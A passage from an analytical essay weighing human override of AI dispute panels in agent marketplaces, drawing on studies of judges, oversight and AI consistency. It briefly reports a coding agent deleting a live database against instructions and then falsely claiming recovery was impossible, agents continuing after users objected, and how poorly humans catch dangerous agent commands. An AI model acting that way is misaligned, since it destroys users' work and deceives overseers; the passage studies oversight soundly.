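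The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. For each group, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges made better decisions than their model did, which suggests that they learned something useful at the hearing. The worse judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was mostly noise.

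NBER's study summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that the worse judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony. The better judges didn't react this way. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on facts such as drug use and ability to pay bail, while the worse judges seemed to care more about demographic factors, including race. The worse judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

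The study is good evidence that a right to overrule does not by itself make decisions more accurate, even when trained officials hold it. It also suggests choosing reviewers by their record rather than their seniority, since the two groups had similar years of experience. An agent institution that gave every qualified person the same power to override would get the average result, which in this city was harmful.

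The comparison with bail is limited in other ways too. A bail judge predicts what a defendant will do, while someone reviewing a late delivery has to work out what happened and may have to interpret what the parties agreed. The judge hears every case, but the reviewer sees only those that are appealed, after the losing party has looked for the panel's mistake. The city's algorithm was a simple points system that left out a lot of relevant information, so a good judge had more to add than a reviewer may have when a panel of language models has read the whole file.

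Bail outcomes are also unusually easy to check. The court eventually learns whether a released defendant came back, but a marketplace may never find out whether the buyer's server was down. The marketplace could use a reviewer for years without knowing *c* or *f*, unless it mixed in test cases with known answers.

The study also holds each judge's release rate fixed. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out how many people the city should jail, which accuracy at a given release rate cannot settle. Similarly, a human who makes bad decisions when overruling AI panels on who was late may still be the right person to decide whether the delivery limit should be one hour or two.

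### Overrides of recent AI systems

Research on newer systems mostly supports the same conclusion. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments, in which humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than people and increased it where the AI wasn't. This roughly matches the purchasing example, in which a human with a fixed error rate does more harm as the AI improves.

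The evidence closest to an agent institution comes from people who supervise coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs commands, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and the blog Hyrax reports that they stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The share people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for less manual approval, so it had an interest in this result, but the gap between people and the classifier is very large.

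With a catch rate of 13.6%, the reviewer in the first row of the table would prevent $680 of harm instead of $3,000. Even if she never overturned a correct ruling, her review would be worth only $180 after the cost of her time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also erodes the skills that supervision requires, which would lower the catch rate further. However, Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task. People may review a few substantial decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

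An override also has to take effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, found that in 25 of 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents, the agent carried on after the user objected. A marketplace can prevent some of these failures by holding the money in escrow, where the agents cannot move it.

Even careful reviewers may have few errors to find. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those items. Combining human and AI answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors had the final say over an AI system's notes from consultations with actors playing patients. The doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit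 in 40% of instances, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits.

Other results are encouraging. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. People alone answered little more than a third correctly, and picking the best AI on the team for each question would have reached about three quarters. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses, but the team's lead over its best AI suggests that these overrides were often right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court filings in cases where the defendant had never responded. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster with an AI tool. In the formula's terms, AI assistance can both raise the catch rate and lower the cost of review.

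### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may stop thinking independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. Reviewers of an AI panel that is usually right would have the same reason to trust it.

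Publishing the panel's reasoning may not solve this. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment with 752 people, each of whom had private information relevant to whether to accept the AI's recommendation. Showing them the AI's reasoning made them trust it more and use their own information less, but a reviewer needs that information to add anything. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that context unavailable to the AI improved the radiologists' performance, but AI predictions on average did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of evidence they had already seen.

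People can err by trusting AI too much or too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, these figures imply roughly 14 harmful overrides and 10 helpful ones in every 100 cases.

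Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a human and the AI judge each case separately, and a second human, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. By the same arithmetic, it produces about six harmful overrides and six helpful ones per 100 cases, so overruling the AI no longer lowers accuracy on balance, but the result isn't much better than the AI alone. It also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Most of the AI systems in these datasets predate today's language models. An agent institution could still use the idea by having the reviewer record her own view of a dispute before she opens the panel's ruling.

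### Overturning only provable errors

Another option is to restrict the grounds for an override by setting a standard of review, the legal term for how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer may change it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a strict standard on AI reviewers, and the results showed that AI reviewers also make harmful overrides.

In Ali's main task, the correct choice among seven policies was the one that served the whole group best among those that satisfied a binding constraint. A reviewing model then examined the proposed choice. When free to replace any proposal, each of the two models tested replaced 85 of 96 correct ones with incorrect ones. Under the strict standard, the reviewer could replace a proposal only if software verified a record proving that the proposal broke the constraint and the replacement did not. This protected all 96 correct proposals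 without reducing repairs to those that broke the constraint.

The strict standard can block improvements to proposals that are permissible but not the best available. In a second task, choosing between portfolios of public projects, reviewers with broad powers could often improve such proposals. Restricting them lowered the share that ended at the best choice by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other. Restricting reviewers is therefore safer if most proposals are likely to be correct already, but broad powers may be worth the damage if most are likely to be acceptable but mediocre.

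Ali used two small models that ran on a single desktop computer, so the exact rates are weak evidence about stronger systems or people. When a follow-up test added an explicit option to keep the proposal, one model kept all 48 correct proposals and the other replaced every one. But a marketplace could apply the same kind of restriction to its human reviewers. It could let them reverse a ruling that misread a timestamp, since the record would show the error, and stop them from reversing one just because they would have ordered a smaller refund.

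## Delay and the loss of finality

Human review takes time even when the human agrees with the AI. Suppose an AI panel takes one minute to decide that a seller delivered late, and orders a $100 refund. The seller appeals to a human, who upholds the ruling three weeks later, after the appeal has spent most of that time in a queue. The marketplace can hold the money until the human decides, which leaves the buyer without it, or pay at once, in which case the buyer can't safely spend it because the human may order it back. Waiting for a reviewer, putting actions on hold during the appeal, and being unable to rely on the ruling are separate problems, and reducing one can make another worse.

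### Where the time goes

The wait depends mostly on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose she needs five minutes for an average appeal, so she can decide 12 an hour. If *a* appeals an hour arrive at random, then by a standard queueing formula the average time from appeal to decision is 1/(12 − *a*) hours. That is 20 minutes for 9 appeals an hour, an hour for 11, and two hours for 11.5. At 12, the queue grows without limit. Agents can file appeals with little effort and at any hour, so a marketplace could go from a short wait to a backlog that keeps growing with little warning. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls the limit on how much one overseer can manage "span of control", a term from management research.

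The reviewer could instead settle each type of question once and let software apply her answer to similar cases, as Architecting Autonomy's *Human Agency at Machine Speed* proposes. That would shorten the queue, but a bad answer would produce thousands of wrong results, a risk the blog acknowledges.

The cost of a delay depends on whether it holds up a payment or stops an agent from working. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a buyer who waits three weeks for $100 loses about 58 cents. If a monitoring system freezes an agent for the same three weeks, and that agent normally earns its owner $500 a day, the owner loses $10,500 and may get nothing back even if the reviewer clears the agent.

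Lost reliance is harder to see because it affects people who never appear before the reviewer. Suppose an agent's plan depends on ten earlier rulings, each with a 2% chance of reversal. If the reversals are independent, the chance that all ten will stand is only 82%. The agent's owner can wait, charge more or buy insurance, but loses time or money by doing so even if no human ever intervenes. A right to override that never expires therefore keeps causing these losses however rarely anyone uses it, while a deadline ends them once it passes.

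### How long courts take

Official statistics show how long parties may wait when the human with final authority is an ordinary judge. The American figures below come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* and, for appeals, its *Median Time Intervals in Months for Cases Terminated on the Merits*. The figures for England and Wales come from the Law Gazette's report of the Ministry of Justice's bulletin for April to June 2026.

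| Stage | Median time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US federal civil case, from filing to its end | 6.9 months | U.S. Courts |
| US federal civil case, from filing to trial | 33.7 months | U.S. Courts |
| US federal appeal, from notice of appeal to final decision | 9.9 months | U.S. Courts |
| Small claim in England and Wales, to trial | 41 weeks | Law Gazette |
| Larger claim in England and Wales, to trial | 55.9 weeks | Law Gazette |

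Most cases end long before a trial. In England and Wales, 94% of judgments in that quarter were default judgments, which courts typically give when a defendant doesn't respond. Medians can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to how quickly judges work. The median in the first row is 6.9 months, but it was 22.5 months a year earlier, probably because the courts had just closed an unusually large number of old cases. Median appeal times also vary by region, from 5.8 to 15.9 months in U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* for the year to June 2026. US cases that go through an appeal take a median of 33.9 months from their first filing.

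These figures make GenLayer's average of 344 days for traditional courts look plausible for a contested case, but its claim that courts cost at least $100,000 looks implausible. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026), people and firms in England and Wales brought 191,000 claims for less than £500 in the last quarter of 2025, which would make no sense if each case cost $100,000. GenLayer's promise of an AI ruling in "seconds" also leaves out the time parties need to collect evidence and negotiate, which takes up much of a court case.

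Arbitration is harder to compare because it is private, and published durations come mainly from the organisations that sell it. It saves time most clearly by limiting appeals. Parties can rarely appeal an award just because the arbitrator made a mistake, so they usually avoid the months a court appeal would take.

An AI can rule in one minute, but a party who takes that ruling to a small claims court could wait 41 weeks. A human reviewer inside the institution could be much faster. AgentCity assumes a review costs $12.50, which would pay for 15 minutes of work by someone earning $50 an hour. The months of waiting come from court procedures and backlogs, so a designer can give humans the final decision without accepting such long delays.

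### Suspending a ruling or enforcing it provisionally

A suspensive appeal stops a ruling from taking effect until the reviewer decides. Under provisional enforcement, the ruling takes effect at once, and the reviewer can later order the parties to undo it. Suspension protects a loser who was in the right but makes a deserving winner wait. Provisional enforcement does the opposite, and it encourages people to rely on something they may have to give back.

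For a payment, it is usually better to enforce the ruling immediately and correct it later if it was wrong. Suppose 14% of appealed rulings are wrong, as in the earlier break-even example, an appeal takes 30 days, and money is worth 10% a year to both sides. Going without $100 for 30 days costs 82 cents. If the marketplace keeps the refund in escrow during the appeal, the buyer bears that cost in the 86% of cases where the panel was right, an average of 71 cents per appeal. If it pays the buyer immediately, the seller bears the cost in the other 14%, an average of 12 cents per appeal.

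However, the seller must be able to recover the money. If more than about 4% of buyers who lose an appeal have disappeared with the refund, holding it in escrow is cheaper. A marketplace could take a standing deposit from each trader, large enough to cover the few refunds the trader may have to return.

Orders to delete data call for the opposite default, which is to wait. Suppose the panel rules that a firm's agent copied a dataset without paying, and orders the firm to delete it. The firm has since added work to the copy that would cost $50,000 to recreate. If the ruling is right, letting the firm use the copy for another 30 days costs the data's owner $200. If the panel has a 14% chance of being wrong, immediate deletion destroys an average of $7,000 of legitimate work, while waiting costs the owner an average of $172. Immediate deletion would be better only if fewer than about 0.4% of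 such rulings were wrong.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) applies the same principle to research, suggesting that institutions may delegate routine, reversible actions broadly and require stronger authorisation for hard-to-reverse ones. But refusing to act can also have irreversible effects. If the firm is selling stolen medical records, each sale during the appeal does harm that no later ruling can undo. The marketplace could lock the data so that the firm can neither sell nor delete it. This would protect both sides until the appeal ends, if the firm hasn't already made another copy.

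It may also be unclear whether an action is reversible. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An institution would be unwise to let an agent decide whether its own actions are reversible enough to skip prior review.

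Provisional enforcement also changes which errors a reviewer corrects. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate can start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later, though stopping it does her some harm. The superior then steps in only when the mistake would hurt her more than the reversal. Similarly, if undoing a refund costs the marketplace $5 in fees and staff time, a reviewer who counts that cost will leave a $3 mistake alone. This may be sensible for the marketplace as a whole, but the person who lost $3 does not get it back.

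Early screening can limit the time under either default. In England and Wales, someone who wants a court to review a public body's decision first needs the court's permission. According to the Ministry of Justice, judges refused permission for 920 of the applications made in 2025 and granted it at least in part for 320. Permission decisions took 90 days on average, and final decisions 148 days. Both averages will probably rise, because they exclude slower cases still pending. An agent institution could screen appeals much faster, perhaps suspending a ruling for an hour while a human checks whether the appeal raises a serious question.

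### When one mistake leads to another

Delaying a review does more damage if errors multiply in the meantime. Yan and colleagues study this with a model of a person who can hand a project to an AI agent and later take it back. In one of their examples, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location. Three minutes later, it reported that some installation steps were missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained them. A false report like this can stay in the agent's working memory and mislead it again.

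In the model, the rate of new incidents is

*μ* + (1 − *e*)*H*,

where *μ* is a constant baseline and *H* is the lingering effect of earlier incidents, which fades over time. The number *e*, between zero and one, is the effort spent on checking. Statisticians call a process of this kind, in which events make further events more likely, a Hawkes process.

The project is always in one of two modes. Under human direction, a person directs the work with the AI's help and chooses how carefully to check it. Under autonomous operation, the AI makes the decisions and the only check is a weak automatic safeguard. Human direction costs more than autonomous operation, and each handover adds a further cost. The supervisor sets how urgently to seek a handover, but not exactly when it happens. The researchers used trial and error to train a policy for switching between the modes, then tested it on 4,096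 simulated projects starting in each mode. On a score that combined the project's quality, risks and costs, the policy did better than staying in either mode throughout.

Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline value reduced the share of time under human control from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that started under AI control, and incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 a run. This increase looks modest because *μ* alone produces about 4.8 incidents a run, which no amount of checking can prevent in the model. Incidents caused by earlier ones rose from about 0.25 to 1.4 a run, and the share of runs with at least three incidents in a short period rose from 36.7% to 57.4%.

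As the handover fee rose from half to twice its baseline, the policy switched less often and tended to leave the initial mode in place. Incidents rose slightly in runs that started under AI control and fell in runs that started under human control. If handover fees are high, the choice of who starts in charge may therefore have a lasting effect.

These results cannot show that human supervision prevents incidents, because the researchers assumed that it does. They built the simulation so that checking weakens the effect of past incidents, and cited experiments in which feedback, including feedback from people, helped AI systems repair code. Real supervisors may do much worse, as the users in Anthropic's tests did. The simulation does illustrate how sharply a sensible supervisor might cut back on checking when it becomes more expensive.

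There is some evidence that incidents cluster. In two sets of records from real AI agents, models that included the history of incidents predicted later ones better than models without it. The analysis was exploratory, and one test set had only 52 incidents. Better prediction also doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, since a difficult task could cause both.

The model also leaves out delay in detecting incidents, which is the delay that matters most here. Its supervisor notices each incident immediately, whereas a marketplace may not learn of a bad ruling until somebody complains. Yan and colleagues expect that late detection would let incidents build up and might make continuous supervision more valuable. They also exclude emergency stops, which a marketplace would need if, for example, an agent were emptying a shared account.

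An AI panel that follows its own precedents could have the same problem. Suppose it misreads the time zone in a delivery log and then relies on that ruling in 200 similar disputes. A human who reviews the first ruling within an hour may have only that one to correct, but after three weeks may have to reverse all of them, along with refunds that the buyers have already spent.

### Whether the right to overrule weakens initiative

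The possibility of an override can also change what people do before any dispute begins. Aghion and Tirole argue that a subordinate has less reason to look for good projects when his superior may overrule him. The search takes effort, and he receives its full benefit, *b*, only if she is uninformed and lets his choice stand. With *E* again the probability that she is informed, he works until the added burden of searching harder equals (1 − *E*)*b*, so he searches less as she becomes more likely to be informed.

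In the earlier example with a $100 project, which held both sides' efforts fixed, the principal earned $66.70 a project on average, before counting the cost of her own attention. If she were informed 50% of the time instead of 10% and the agent's effort didn't change, she would earn $81.50. But if the agent's costs are such that his chance of being informed is always 1 − *E*, that chance would fall from 90% to 50%, and she would earn $67.50. Her extra attention would then gain her only $0.80 a project instead of $14.80.

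She might respond by giving up the right to overrule him. If he values her favourite project 70% as much as his own, his chance of being informed would rise to 65%. But her earnings would fall to $63, because he would now choose the project whenever he was informed. In this example, her authority does reduce his initiative, but that is not a good enough reason to give up the authority.

The argument applies best when the subordinate has to discover something new. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and closer monitoring improves behaviour. Deciding whether a delivery arrived within an hour is closer to following a known rule. Frequent overrides may do more harm when agents write proposals for a marketplace, because that work leaves more room for initiative.

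It is less clear that AI agents would respond like the subordinate in the model. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that such theories largely predate modern AI and don't consider organisations in which an adaptive AI model makes decisions. An agent whose model and instructions stay fixed has no salary or career to protect, and might search just as hard if humans overrule half its proposals.

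Training could produce a similar effect without anything like ambition. Suppose developers reward an agent for each proposal that humans accept and penalise it for the computing power it uses. Frequent overrides lower the reward for searching, so the agent may learn to search less or to make only safe proposals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that an AI agent's conduct can diverge from its principal's aims without any self-interest, and that the agent may keep learning after the principal delegates authority to it. This makes the effect possible, but someone would have to test whether overrides cause it.

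The owners of AI agents fit the original argument much better, because they pay to develop an agent and expect to profit from it. A firm that might spend $1 million on a better negotiating agent will hesitate if a human panel could cancel the agent's deals. The lack of finality can also hurt people who rely on rulings. A seller who wins the right to use a dataset may postpone building a product around it until the ruling is final.

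However, an override can encourage investment by protecting an owner from a bad ruling. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates care less about keeping control of a decision when their superior's choice is likely to suit them too. Similarly, owners may accept a reviewer with broad powers if they trust it, and may avoid a market where an AI panel could wrongly take their money with no appeal. The effect on investment depends partly on whether owners expect the reviewer to correct errors or create them.

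A promise to overrule only serious mistakes might preserve subordinates' initiative, but the person who makes it can usually break it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can build a reputation for leaving small matters alone. An agent institution can also use software that makes a payment irreversible after a fixed period, even for the reviewer.

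### What the delay is for

Some delay is useful because people need time to find errors and object to them. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) defends "structured friction" in law, including the time procedures take and the practice of giving reasons. He is arguing against Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's proposal to have computers resolve legal questions almost instantly. Markou argues that when one automated process detects a violation, decides the case and enforces the result, nobody can give reasons or challenge them before the consequences arrive. He also thinks legal rules stay open to change partly because people can dispute how they apply.

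Markou writes about legal systems, but one of his examples, online platforms, resembles agent marketplaces. Platforms often remove content or suspend accounts immediately, and typically route appeals through the same infrastructure that made the first decision. He accepts that courts are slow, expensive and unequally accessible, and that this does harm, especially to people least able to bear it. He does not try to show that any particular delay is worth the harm it causes.

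The DAO's delay on withdrawals helped because many people were watching and could do something about the theft. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that checks before irreversible actions offer little protection unless reviewers have the time, information and competence to judge an action and a practical ability to refuse it. A three-week delay does not meet these conditions if nobody reads the queue.

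Lengthening the appeal window also brings diminishing returns. Suppose people take two days on average to discover a wrong ruling, with a constant chance of discovery over time. They would discover 39% of the errors within a one-day window and 97% within a week. Extending the window to the 41 weeks of an English small claim could catch at most another 3%, and would keep everyone affected by the correct rulings waiting. On these assumptions, a marketplace should allow days for an appeal, even though its agents can finish a trade in seconds.

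Other errors take much longer to find. A slight bias towards large sellers might be visible only across thousands of rulings, long after the parties have spent the money. Keeping every refund provisional until then would be very expensive. The marketplace could let individual rulings become final after a week, correct the rule for future cases once somebody finds the bias, and use a common fund to compensate the sellers who lost because of it.

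## Inconsistent human rulings and shared AI errors

Giving a human final authority can also make rulings less predictable. Suppose two sellers each deliver one minute past a one-hour limit, and an AI panel requires both to pay a full refund. Both appeal. One human reviewer upholds the refund, while another cuts it in half. One seller then pays twice as much as the other only because a different person reviewed the appeal.

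A single reviewer can also be inconsistent, strict on Monday and lenient on Friday. And human rulings can depart from the institution's own precedents even when all the reviewers agree with each other. Suppose the panel orders full refunds in 1,000 such cases, and humans halve the refund in the 20 that sellers appeal. The other 980 sellers pay twice as much as those 20 because they didn't appeal. Training the reviewers would not help them. The marketplace would have to apply the human rulings to everyone, by changing the rule or instructing the panel to follow them.

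Consistent rulings can still be incorrect. A panel that reads every timestamp in the wrong time zone treats all sellers alike and is wrong about many of them. A correct ruling can also be unfair to the person it binds. If the buyer's server rejected a delivery twice before accepting it at minute 61, the seller broke the rule as written, but few people would think she deserves to lose the whole payment. A reviewer who excuses her makes a fairer decision, but rulings become less consistent unless other reviewers excuse everyone in her position. Some disputes may have no single correct answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks an AI model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" has already assumed that the word has one.

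### Federal judges and AI models on the same cases

Inconsistency is hard to measure in real courts because no two cases have the same facts. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving many judges the same case file. Spamann and Klöhn did so in 2016 with 31 US federal judges, and Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The file came from a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior Yugoslav officer had supplied a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his support specifically towards those crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that required such proof, which pointed to reversing the conviction, and the other half received one that did not. The experimenters also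 described the defendant either as a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or as a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither description had any bearing on the legal issue.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which changing the defendant shifted the share of judges who upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. There were only about 15 judges for each defendant, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. GPT-4o instead followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character, much as law students had done in a later run of the experiment. Posner and Saran also prompted it to behave like a federal judge, without success.

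A war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a car-accident case in *Silicon Formalism*. The case comes from a 2024 study in which Klerman and Spamann gave it to 61 federal judges. A passenger sues the friend who was driving, and her pain, suffering and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas caps damages for such losses at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

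Some judges sat in an imagined Wyoming court, where a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived. They also swapped the two states' roles and varied which side was more sympathetic, for instance by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer, which made eight versions in all. Each judge had 50 minutes, a brief from each side and the full text of the sources cited.

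The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Only some older models, which do not reason through a problem before answering, did slightly worse than the judges. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic side.

With two possible answers, a coin toss would be right half the time. If the judges split about evenly on every version, two of them reading the same file would disagree about half the time. The average alone doesn't prove this, since judges who always chose Kansas would also have been right in half the versions without ever disagreeing. But Posner and Saran describe the rulings as rather random, which suggests that the judges did disagree.

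There is also evidence that the same judge's rulings vary from day to day. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study of Louisiana courts in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. They also cite a finding that parole rulings become less favourable as a session goes on and recover after a meal break, but this evidence is weaker because other researchers attribute much of the pattern to the order in which cases come up.

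### Whether departing from a rule can be a merit

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. They count any departure from the law as an error but acknowledge that a vague standard such as South Dakota's may leave judges some discretion. They also draw on legal realism, which holds that judges depart from rules for moral, ideological and policy reasons. On this view, some apparent mistakes help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes an earlier version of *Judge AI*, which calls the apparent weakness of human judges "actually a strength" because they can avoid the bad outcomes that rules sometimes produce. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students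 as judges.

The car-accident experiment gives this argument little support. If the judges had set the law aside to help whoever deserved it more, the sympathetic side should have won more often, and it didn't. They may have pursued some aim that the experimenters did not vary, but near-random rulings are a poor way to pursue justice. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges did respond to the defendant, but the two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse. Remorse is also a much better reason for a shorter sentence than for a different verdict on whether the defendant aided the crimes.

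The argument is more convincing as a criticism of AI judges. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the humans' did. But while the humans balanced law and justice, the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

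A marketplace whose panel behaved this way could tell it to apply the one-hour limit, but the panel would then penalise the seller whose buyer had a broken server. Telling the panel to be fair might lead it to stop treating the limit as a rule. A written exception for server failures would be both fair and consistent, but somebody has to foresee the problem. Human appeals are useful for the cases nobody foresaw, especially if each appeal leads to a written exception that the panel then applies to everyone.

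Showing the panel the human rulings may not be enough to make it follow them. Katz and Zamir found that precedents had little effect on the models' decisions, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent closely in the war-crimes appeal. The institution would have to test whether its own panel follows the rulings it is shown.

### Whether AI rulings are stable

Several studies find that AI models are inconsistent as well. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions from real cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even on settings meant to remove randomness. Posner and Saran report that this happened with up to half the questions for some models.

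Rewording had an even larger effect in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a car's GPS system counts as an "accessory", and worded each question in nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, another reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine wordings. The researchers warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want.

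Those results exaggerate the problem for current systems. The researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and they took each model's first word as its answer, leaving no room for reasoning. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether you disagree that someone is not covered, would confuse people too. GPT-4, the most capable model they tested, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes.

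Tests of newer models give better results. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether 200 items broke a safety policy. The model changed 6.3% of its verdicts when the same test was rerun, and rewording the policy without changing its meaning caused no additional changes. Making the policy more lenient changed 59% of the verdicts, all in the expected direction. The study still rates the model as fragile, because 31% of the verdict changes under rewording were on clear items, where the rewording should have made no difference.

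In a test closer to a contract dispute, Arbel and Hoffman asked models whether one party should win and, in a separate session, whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the other cases, a model in effect found for both parties or for neither.

Older models and those that must answer at once therefore seem to be the least stable, but other models still show some instability. If the 6.3% figure carried over to a marketplace, about 60 of every 1,000 rulings would change if the same model ruled on the disputes again. The marketplace could make use of this instability by asking the model each question several times in different words and sending disputes with mixed answers to a human.

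Even if an AI model interprets legal language consistently, its answers may be the wrong kind of evidence. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that AI legal interpretation has an "epistemic gap" as well as a reliability gap, because nobody has shown that a model's output measures what words mean to the people using them. They compare relying on that output to surveying breakfast-cereal consumers about the temperature of the sun, which could give a very stable answer to the wrong question.

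Arbel and Hoffman tried to close this gap by using questions with known answers. They hid a clause in a real contract, described a dispute the clause would settle, and asked people and models to choose among four outcomes. Across three contracts, ordinary people were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and six recent models 88%. The models scored 87% on another 119 contracts, most of them filed too recently to have been in their training data. This is good evidence that models can infer what parties agreed from the rest of a contract, but weaker evidence about points the parties never considered, since no hidden clause settles those.

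Models can also disagree because they apply different values. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment that asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if they could fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time in the basic version, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A panel's ruling on a question like this would depend on which models were on it. If 60% of the available validators ran models that favoured sellers, a random panel of five would find for the seller 68% of the time, and two buyers with identical complaints could easily get opposite results.

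### Why agreement among AI judges can mislead

If a model makes the same mistake every time, asking it again will not reveal the mistake, but asking other models might. Condorcet's jury theorem, which GenLayer cites in support of its escalating panels, describes when this works. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and the judges err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. With five such judges, each right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three err in the same case, which happens about 6% of the time.

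The benefit depends heavily on whether the judges err independently. In every column of the following table, each judge is right 80% of the time. In the middle column, 15% of cases contain something that misleads every judge, and the judges err independently in the other cases.

| Judges | Independent errors | 15% of cases mislead everyone | All err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
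| 5 | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 11 | 99% | 85% | 80% |

In the middle column, five judges catch nearly all the errors that any number of judges could catch. Enlarging the panel can even reduce accuracy on a type of case that most judges get wrong. If each judge independently has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time on a panel of five and 25% of the time on a panel of eleven.

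Current models share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.21, where zero would mean no relationship and one would mean that they always erred together. When *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

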